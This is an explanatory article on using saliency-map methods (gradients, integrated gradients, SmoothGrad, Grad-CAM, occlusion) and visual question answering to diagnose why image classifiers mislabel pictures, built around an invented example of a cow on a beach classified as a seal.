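# Saliency maps and visual question answering as diagnostics of image classifier failures

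## What has to be explained when an image classifier fails?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. Researchers most often test them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 photographs in its validation set. When a classifier makes a mistake, it outputs a wrong label without giving a reason. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) argues that the reason is hard to find because the network's computation is too long to follow and its inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own.

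Saliency maps and visual question answering both try to explain why a classifier failed. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that influenced the output. Visual question answering produces descriptions in words by answering questions such as "What is the animal standing on?" In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a brown cow on a beach "seal", and someone has to find out why. The numbers given for this example below are also invented.

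### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A series of layers transforms these numbers, and the last layer computes one number for each class, the class score (or logit). The softmax function then turns the scores *S* into probabilities *P*. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes:

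P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

Suppose there are only three classes, and the cow photograph gets a score of 4 for "seal", 3 for "cow" and 1 for "sandbar". The probabilities are then 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, and the label is "seal".

A class's probability can change even when its score does not. If the "cow" score fell from 3 to 1, the probability of "seal" would rise to 91% with no change in the "seal" score. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used class scores rather than probabilities to visualise what a network had learned about a class.

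A classifier's design determines how it turns pixels into scores. A convolutional network slides small filters across its input. Each filter responds where the input matches the pattern it has learned, and the grid of its responses is called a feature map. *Interpretability*, a university lecture (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), gives the example of a layer with 128 feature maps of 13 by 13 cells each. At that size, each cell summarises a whole region of the photograph. Early layers mostly pick out edges, and late layers respond to objects.

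*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square into a list of numbers called a patch token. At that size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra token, the class token, in front. In the network's layers, every token then takes in information from every other. In a small example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), nine patches and a class token go in, ten vectors come out, and the label depends only on the class token's final vector.

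A network's activations are the numbers its layers produce as it processes a picture. The network has encoded a fact about the picture if that fact can be recovered from its activations.

If we brighten a single pixel very slightly, the gradient for that pixel is the resulting change in the "seal" score divided by the change in brightness. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues explain that a large gradient marks a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot. The gradient describes tiny changes to this one photograph, so it may not predict what would happen to the score if the whole beach disappeared.

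### The instruments

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a value for its influence on the score of a chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues built theirs from gradients. Bau describes a cruder method, which slides a small grey square over the picture and records how far the score drops at each position. For one photograph of a Pomeranian, the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. Because the map depends on the chosen class, the cow photograph has one map for "seal" and another for "cow", and they may look quite different. For example, the "seal" map might be bright on the wet sand and dark on the animal.

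Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in words about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its open-ended form and collected about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images, such as "What is just under the tree?" They pointed out that such questions can pick out background details and context, which a general caption tends to skip. Diagnosing a classifier's failure often requires information about the background. The survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), *Visual question answering*, sorts questions by the information they require, such as counts, attributes, actions or spatial relations.

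Today, a vision-language model usually answers questions about an image. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, defines this as a model that takes visual and textual inputs and returns text, scores or structured predictions. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes how the two families relevant here differ. Contrastive models such as CLIP encode image and text separately and are trained to bring matching pairs close together, so they can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Generative models convert the image into tokens and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer.

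A diagnostic question is a question about an image, asked to find out why a classifier failed on it. An ordinary classifier cannot answer because it can output only its classes, so a person or a separate vision-language model answers instead, and the answers describe the photographs. Suppose that 160 of 200 misclassified cows are standing on beaches, compared with 4 of 200 correctly classified ones. That is a strong pattern, and finding it does not require examining the classifier's internals. If the failing model is itself a generative vision-language model, one can also ask it directly. The answer is then that model's own description of the picture, which is a different kind of evidence.

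Unlike saliency maps and visual question answering, an internal probe tests whether a particular fact can be recovered from a model's activations. The probe is a small model trained to recover that fact. Krishna and Kamath describe freezing the network, collecting its activations for many examples, labeling each example with the fact, training a simple classifier on 90% of them and testing it on the rest. They advise keeping the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the fact on its own. For the beach photograph, a probe might show that the shape of a cow is clearly readable from the activations, even though the classifier's label was "seal".

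*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, if all the cows in a probe's training photographs stand on pasture, the probe may have learned to detect grass. Its accuracy is informative only if the test photographs include some cows away from grass and some pastures with no cows.

### Four causes

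The first possibility to rule out is that the classifier was right. The cow photograph may also show a seal in the foreground that the annotator didn't record. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class. One picture labelled "pier" contains a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake that the annotators could identify only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

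Wrong labels are especially common among the failures that look most interesting. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on these images and kept the 1,892 that every one of them got wrong. Among those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. Someone who studies these errors without checking the labels is therefore mostly studying annotation mistakes. Checking is also imperfect, since two independent relabelings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Still, many real errors remain. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models of the time. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, but the reviewers found 40% obviously wrong.

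If the label is sound, the classifier may have relied on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass is a useful sign of "cow", and sand may be an equally useful sign of "seal". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who also use the cow example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on real photographs. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cattle on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

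"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras and tested it both at the same places and at new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. When the pictures were cropped to the animal, the rates fell to 8% and 20%. The surroundings clearly contributed to the errors, but the error rate on cropped pictures was still more than twice as high at new places as at familiar ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the only cause.

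Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that networks learn simple features when several would do, and that validation images usually contain the same correlations as the training images. The seal-and-cow classifier could score 95% on a test set where nearly every cow stands on grass. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models, including cases where a model describes a person as wet because there is a lake nearby. A vision-language model used to answer diagnostic questions about a classifier may therefore have the same fault as the classifier.

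The other two causes concern the right evidence. The network may never have encoded it. Beery and colleagues list what can make an animal hard to see in a photograph: poor light, motion blur, small size, occlusion, camouflage and partial views. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame check the neighbouring frames, which a classifier working on single images does not have. The cow on the beach may be so far away that it covers only a dozen pixels after the software shrinks the photograph. The network can also fail to encode the evidence in a clear picture, if grass predicted cows so well in training that the network never developed features for a cow's shape.

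Alternatively, the classifier may have encoded the evidence without using it, so the evidence can be read from the activations but did not lead to the right output. In a vision transformer, for example, the patch tokens over the animal may hold its shape, while too little of that information reaches the class token to outweigh the sand. Krishna and Kamath cite 2025 work that found such cases in vision-language models.

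These causes can occur together. A spurious cue explains why the wrong score rose, while the last two causes explain why the evidence that should have prevented this did not. The classifier may well have failed on the beach cow both because it relied on the sand and because it neglected the cow's shape. Distinguishing the causes matters because they need different repairs. Delzer and Bender describe a correction method, deep feature reweighting, that retrains only the network's final layer on a small balanced set of images. This could correct the error if the activations already encode the cow's shape, but not if the network never encoded it.

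### Where, what and why

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, and visual question answering describes what the image contains, but neither identifies the cause of a failure. If the map for "seal" highlights the sand in a photo of a cow, the classifier may have responded to the sand's colour, its texture or the wet sheen at the water's edge. The map also doesn't show whether the classifier detected the cow. An answer such as "mostly on beaches" names the setting, but doesn't show whether the setting influenced the classifier. People may photograph cows on beaches from further away, in which case the cause is the cow's size in the image rather than the sand.

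Saliency maps and visual question answering are more useful together than alone. If a classifier misidentifies cows, the maps highlight sand, and visual question answering finds sand in many of the failed images, then the sand is a plausible cause. Testing this requires changing the sand while keeping the cow the same, then checking whether the classifier's scores change.

### Faithful and plausible

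Explanations can also be wrong, and the wrong ones are often convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which people tend to conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it reflects what the model computed.

Suppose a saliency map of the beach photograph is bright on the cow's flank, and an engineer concludes that the classifier mistook a smooth dark body for a seal's. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful if recolouring the flank leaves the "seal" score unchanged and replacing the sand with grass sharply lowers it. Now suppose a second map highlights only specks along the waterline, which look like noise. If covering those specks lowers the score and covering as many pixels elsewhere does not, the map is faithful, at least on this point, even though few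 people would have found it plausible.

Explanations in words carry the same risk. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will sound right, but it isn't guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. A vision-language model may be doing something similar when it explains its answer "seal" by citing the animal's sleek body.

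Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need an explanation. They also argue that the test should not use correct labels. If a classifier mislabels a cow because it relied on the sand in the background, anyone who grades maps by how well they cover the cow will reject a map that correctly highlights the sand. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method is faithful everywhere, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary between models and between kinds of input.

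The distinction is still in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the condition that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. "The sand raised the seal score" meets this condition because it predicts that the score will drop if the sand is removed. "The classifier responded to the overall feel of the scene" fails because it makes no specific prediction that a photograph of a cow could contradict.

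## How is a saliency map computed from gradients?

To find out which pixels a classifier relied on, one can compute the gradient of the class score, which estimates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass computes this for every pixel. Changing the pixels one at a time and measuring the score would be much slower, because a 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 of them. Most saliency methods start from the gradient and then try to correct a flaw in it.

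### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with the simplest possible classifier, one whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S = w·x + b. There, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but very close to a given photograph it behaves almost like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradient:

w = ∂S(c)/∂x, computed at the photograph x.

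Each pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue. The pixel's value in the saliency map is the largest absolute value of the three. For example, if a pixel's gradients are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its value in the map is 0.7.

Dropping the sign of the gradient loses information, but the sign is hard to interpret in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient, because brightening the ball raises the class score, while a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, though both are evidence for "ball". They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps values at about the 99th percentile. Maps made from the same gradients can therefore look quite different, depending on how the software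 handles signs and extreme values.

This kind of map is useful for finding objects. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest, even though their network had learned only from image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. They had to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because a map may mark only an object's most distinctive part.

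The plain gradient has two defects when used to diagnose a particular answer. Its maps are noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture, and it can miss evidence when the classifier has plenty of it.

### Saturation, and gradient times input

The second defect is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that amounts to

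f(x) = min(x, 1).

Let x be the amount of sand in a photograph and f(x) the resulting evidence for "seal". The output f(x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and without any sand it would be 0, so the sand accounts for the whole output. But slightly more or less sand at x = 2 wouldn't change the output, so the gradient there is 0 and a plain gradient map would leave the sand dark.

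An early modification multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

contribution of pixel i = x(i) × ∂S(c)/∂x(i).

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product of the gradient and the pixel value as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel became zero. This is closer to what a person diagnosing an error wants to know. In a classifier that is a weighted sum, the product is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score. The maps also look cleaner, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, because an edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. If black is stored as 0, the product is zero for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

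Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient still gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues showed the effect in a network trained to detect DNA sequences that contain two short patterns, where gradient times input missed one of the two. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different results for two networks that compute the same function.

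### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to keep true gradients but to collect them along a path. The method starts from a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of evidence, and blends it step by step into the photograph. At each step it computes the gradient. The contribution of pixel i is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by how far the pixel travelled:

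Integrated gradients gives pixel i the score IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂S(c)/∂x(i) dα, where the gradient is taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α runs from 0 to 1.

For f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, so the method correctly attributes the whole output to x.

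In practice, a computer adds up gradients at a finite number of points. With five equally spaced points in the same example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the five gradients are 1 and the result is 0.8. With 101 points, it is 0.99. Developers can detect this shortfall without knowing the exact contributions, because those always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the exact value, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it doesn't match.

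The softmax function is another source of saturation, as Sankaran explains in the lecture *Saliency Maps* (2026). When a classifier is very confident, the softmax flattens out, and the gradient of the *probability* is close to zero even for important pixels. Using class scores avoids this problem, but units inside the network can still saturate.

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, provided that its score is near zero. But the formula multiplies by x(i) − x′(i), so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution, however much the classifier relied on it. If a classifier answers "seal" because of a black shape on the sand, a map computed from a black baseline will leave that shape dark. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues that any fixed colour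 has this problem, since black and grey can both carry information in a photograph. It prefers inpainting, in which a second model fills the area with plausible scenery. It also notes that most image software first subtracts the average training image. A programmer who then passes in zeros is usually using a grey baseline, perhaps without realising it.

The reputation of integrated gradients as mathematically privileged needs qualification. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that collect gradients along a path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again from four other sets of axioms. Mucsányi and colleagues give such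 proofs little weight in general, because different axioms single out different methods and none of the axioms is strictly necessary.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two attribution methods divide the credit differently. The function is min(x1, x2), evaluated at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller input along the whole straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value instead switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. In each order, the credit goes to whichever input comes second, so each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. If a classifier outputs "seal" only when it detects both sand and a dark shape, there may be no fact about how much each contributed to an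 error.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the specks. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that they come from the gradient's behaviour at very small scales. To check, they moved a photograph a tiny distance towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The classifier's answer stayed correct all the way, but the gradient for a single pixel swung widely. If the gradient is that unstable, its value at one exact point means little, and a local average should mean more:

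SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), summed over n noisy copies of the photograph,

where M is the plain gradient map and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little change beyond 50 copies.

The evidence that SmoothGrad helps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They had no ground truth to compare with, and they acknowledge that the specks might accurately reflect what the network does. If so, SmoothGrad would make the map look more plausible while making it less faithful to the network.

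The averaging also adds some noise. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a pixel has the value 0.95, then with σ at 0.15, that pixel exceeds 1 in about 37% of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise to such out-of-range samples, finds this noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts its share as high as 12.6%.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example of min(x, 1) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes fewer than one copy in a thousand below 1, so the average gradient stays practically zero. However, Smilkov and colleagues also averaged integrated-gradients maps, instead of plain gradient maps, over noisy copies and found that the maps became more coherent.

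### Guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also produce a cleaner map. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at every unit whose input was negative. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", ignores the unit's input and blocks every negative gradient. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that the deconvnet failed to produce sharp images for the higher layers of their network, so they combined the two rules. Their method, guided backpropagation, lets a gradient through only if both the unit's input and the gradient are positive.

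Four units with invented numbers show the difference:

| Unit's input | Gradient arriving from above | Ordinary backward pass | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting map shows which pixels feed into the unit under study through an unbroken chain of positive effects. It is usually the sharpest kind of map. But it is no longer the gradient of anything, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and the discarded negative values would have distinguished one class from another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. They also showed 43 crowd workers guided maps of pictures with two kinds of object, and the workers correctly identified which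 one the map depicted 44% of the time.

This is a serious defect for anyone studying errors, because a map for the wrong class that looks like the map for the right one can't explain why the classifier preferred the wrong one. Sankaran notes that guided backpropagation also largely fails the randomization tests that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that differs between classes, so they used the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of single pixels. These feature maps respond to object parts and preserve their approximate locations. The method, Grad-CAM, has three steps.

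First, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map A(k). Second, it averages the gradients over each map's Z cells, which gives one weight per feature map:

α(k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂S(c)/∂A(k, i, j), summed over all cells (i, j).

The weight is an estimate of how much that feature counts for the class. Third, it adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

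Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σ α(k) A(k) ), summed over all feature maps k.

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with invented numbers:

A1 = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], with weight 0.5

A2 = [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with weight −0.2

The first contributes [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] and the second [[0, −0.6], [−0.2, 0]]. Their sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]], and setting the negative values to zero gives the map [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right cell supports the class most, and the top left cell half as much. The other two cells count against the class, so they are blank in the map. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because regions with those values probably belong to other classes in the picture.

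The averaging in the second step discards information about where a feature matters. Suppose the weight of 0.5 for A1 came from the gradients [[0.8, 0.4], [0.6, 0.2]]. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would give 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the top left and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the bottom right, the reverse of Grad-CAM's ranking. Grad-CAM gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears, which may be wrong for a network that uses position.

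The map is also coarse. In the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the last layer has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 photograph. They stretch the map to the photograph's size, which makes it look smoother than the underlying data. A bright patch over a cow's legs and the sand beneath them may well come from one or two cells.

Grad-CAM is based on an older method, CAM, which worked only for networks of a particular design and often required retraining. Grad-CAM needs no change to the network, and it can use scores for outputs other than object classes, such as answers to questions. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a visual question answering model that was given a picture of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" its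 cap.

To restore fine detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For a tiger cat, the product shows the stripes and leaves out the dog next to the cat. With these maps, the crowd workers named the right object 61% of the time instead of 44%. But only the coarse Grad-CAM map depends much on the class. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which would produce much the same lines for "dog", so a crisp stripe in the product is weak evidence that the stripe mattered for "tiger cat".

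### Occlusion as a comparison

Occlusion, the method of the sliding grey square, uses no gradients. The value of a region r is the drop in the class score when the square covers it:

occlusion(r) = S(c) for the photograph − S(c) for the photograph with r covered.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, recorded both the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. In the photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the label became "tennis ball". A gradient map can't show this change, because it is computed without running the classifier on the covered image.

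Occlusion makes a large change to the input, so it works even where min(x, 1) is flat. Removing all the sand takes the output from 1 to 0. However, occlusion can miss evidence that is duplicated. If f = min(x1 + x2, 1), with x1 = 1 for sand on the left and x2 = 1 for sand on the right, covering either side leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both sides zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each side 0.5. A square large enough to cover both sides would reveal the effect, but the person running the test has to think of trying one.

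The method is also slow. Moving a 32-pixel grey square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224 by 224 photograph takes 625 runs of the classifier, while Grad-CAM needs one run and part of a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that the score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like a photograph with a grey square in it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging whether the other maps are faithful, because it measures the effect of changing the input. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. They present this as a success for Grad-CAM, which did score higher than guided backpropagation, but 0.25 is still low. Removing a region that Grad-CAM marks as important will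 often not change the score much.

### Maps for an error: the predicted class and the correct class

To study VGG-16's mistakes, Selvaraju and colleagues drew one Guided Grad-CAM map for the class the network chose and another for the correct class. For the cow on the beach, the "seal" map shows which parts of the picture supported the wrong answer, and the "cow" map shows whether any supported the right one.

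Placing the two side by side can mislead, because a region may raise both scores. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that integrated gradients gives these contributions:

| Region | To the "seal" score | To the "cow" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Animal's flank | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The sand is by far the brightest region of the "seal" map, but it raises the "cow" score nearly as much, so it hardly affects which class wins. The flank is almost dark in the "seal" map, yet it contributes most to the "seal" score's lead over "cow".

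Explaining the difference S(seal) − S(cow) directly is therefore better. Under softmax, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so its sign determines which label is more probable. For the plain gradient with its signs kept, and for integrated gradients, the map of the difference is the seal map minus the cow map. This does not hold for methods that drop signs or set negative values to zero. If the negative value for "cow" were set to zero, the flank in the table would get 0.2 instead of 0.8.

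Smilkov and colleagues drew such difference maps for pictures with two objects, using one colour per class. They first rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1. This makes the colours easy to compare, but it gives a weak map the same range as a strong one. The values also no longer add up to the difference between the class scores. In their pictures, SmoothGrad separated the classes best and guided backpropagation worst.

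A region can also be evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues find such regions by reversing the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM's second step and leaving the rest unchanged. In the 2-by-2 example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map becomes [[0, 0.6], [0.2, 0]], which is positive in exactly the two cells that were zero in the ordinary map. They call this a counterfactual explanation because removing what those regions show should make the network more confident in the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" should highlight the dog.

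For diagnosing an error, the negated map for the correct class is useful because it shows which regions lower that class's score. The regions that lower the "cow" score may differ from those that raise the "seal" score, and the difference affects how to fix the error. If the sand lowers the "cow" score, the classifier has in effect learned that cows don't stand on sand, and training on pictures of cows on beaches might correct it. The map is only a prediction, so one still has to remove the region and check whether the "cow" score rises.

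### "Why P rather than Q?"

Difference maps help least when classes look alike. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) observe in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that when a classifier mistakes a Laysan albatross for a frigatebird, the usual map highlights the whole bird, as it does when the answer is right. To explain why the classifier chose the wrong class over the correct one, their method corrects the error inside the network and records what had to change.

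The method needs the misclassified image and a set of correctly classified ones, 20 in their experiments. It runs each through the network up to the last convolutional layer and then estimates how much each location there contributes. This step, the "saliency partition", uses no gradients. It weakens the features around one location with a smooth dip, finishes the computation and records how far the prediction falls:

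contribution of a location = prediction with all features − prediction with that location damped.

Zhang and colleagues describe this method as an approximation to the Shapley value. The approximation is rough because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of present and absent features, while this method removes one location from an otherwise complete image. Like occlusion, the method may overlook evidence that appears twice.

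The method then repairs the misclassified image's prediction. It takes the location that contributes most to the prediction and replaces its features with features from one of the correctly classified images, choosing a replacement that is similar to the original and raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats this until the label is right, for up to 100 rounds.

Comparing the features before and after gives two maps. With h for the features and s for the contributions:

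"invariant" map = s(before) × ReLU(h(before) − h(after)) / Σ ReLU(h(before) − h(after))

"dominant" map = s(after) × ReLU(h(after) − h(before)) / Σ ReLU(h(after) − h(before))

The first map marks features that the repair weakened, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the reason for the wrong answer. (The name "invariant" is confusing, since these features changed.) The second marks features that the repair strengthened, which they take to be necessary for the correct answer. For a cactus wren that the network had labelled a roadrunner, the first map showed the head and the second showed the feet.

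Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on images of bird and dog species. In the deletion test, they blurred the most salient pixels first, which should make the class score fall fast if the map is good. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred image and restored the most salient pixels first, which should make the score rise fast. On birds, with a ResNet-50 network, their method scored 10.3 on deletion, where lower is better, and 43.0 on insertion, where higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 18.6 and 36.4. On birds with VGG-16, however, another recent method did better on insertion, scoring 39.3 to their method's 34.3.

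These tests show that the marked pixels matter to the score, but not that the network chose "roadrunner" because of the head. The method finds one sequence of replacements that corrects the label, and others might too. The patched features also come from several birds, so they may not match any possible photograph. The result is best read as a precise hypothesis that changing the head in the picture should change the label.

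### Vision transformers

Several of these methods work on vision transformers without modification. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need only a class score and its gradient, and occlusion needs only the score. A natural choice for occlusion is to cover whole patches.

Grad-CAM requires more work because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps, only a vector, or token, for each patch and a class token. One can set the class token aside and arrange the patch tokens by their position in the image, so 196 tokens form a 14 by 14 grid. The first number in every token then forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on. The Grad-CAM formulas apply to these maps as before.

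The choice of layer matters more in a transformer than in a convolutional network. If the transformer predicts the label from the class token, nothing uses the patch tokens after the last layer. The gradient of every class score with respect to them is therefore exactly zero, and the Grad-CAM map is blank whatever the picture shows. Taking the patch tokens from before the last attention step fixes this, because they can still influence the class token there. Attention also lets every token take in information from every other, so late in the network the token at the cow's position may hold information about the sand. A bright cell shows where the network stored the information, which may not be where it came from in the photograph.

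Guided backpropagation transfers badly, since its rule is about ReLUs and the standard vision transformer uses a smoother function in their place.

A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other, can also be used as a saliency map, but an incomplete one. Sundararajan and colleagues cautioned in 2017, about an older kind of network, that attention is only one of the routes by which an input can influence an output. The same is true of transformers, because each token also carries its own vector forward from layer to layer. Attention weights alone are also of limited use for diagnosing errors, because the network computes them before any class score, so the map is the same for "seal" as for "cow". Distinguishing the two requires the gradient of a class score, for instance by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient.

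The saliency partition has not made this move yet. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two convolutional networks and name transformers as future work.

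## What have saliency maps uncovered about particular failures?

Researchers have used saliency maps to explain single mistakes and to find spurious cues that affect whole classes of pictures. A map can only suggest which region is responsible, so the value of each case depends on whether the researchers tested that suggestion. Some edited the picture or changed the training data to see whether the classifier's answer changed, while others relied on the map alone.

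### VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet

Selvaraju and colleagues published four images that VGG-16 misclassified, each with Guided Grad-CAM maps for the predicted and the correct class. The network classified a picture labelled "volcano" as "sandbar". The "sandbar" map highlighted the foreground, and the "volcano" map highlighted the volcano. The network classified another picture as "syringe", an error they think a person would struggle to understand without the map. They conclude that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations", and attribute all four errors partly to ambiguity between classes.

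The volcano picture supports this conclusion, but the map adds little. The picture shows both a volcano and a sandbar, and ImageNet allows only one label, so anyone who looks at the foreground can see why the classifier answered "sandbar". The "syringe" map is more useful because it highlights something people would not have connected with the answer. However, Selvaraju and colleagues report no test in which covering that part of the picture changed the answer. Such a test matters because Guided Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with occlusion in their comparison.

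The gallery also has only four pictures, while VGG-16 got 30.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures wrong, or about 15,000. Some of these mistakes evidently have maps that make sense to a person, but the gallery can't show whether most do.

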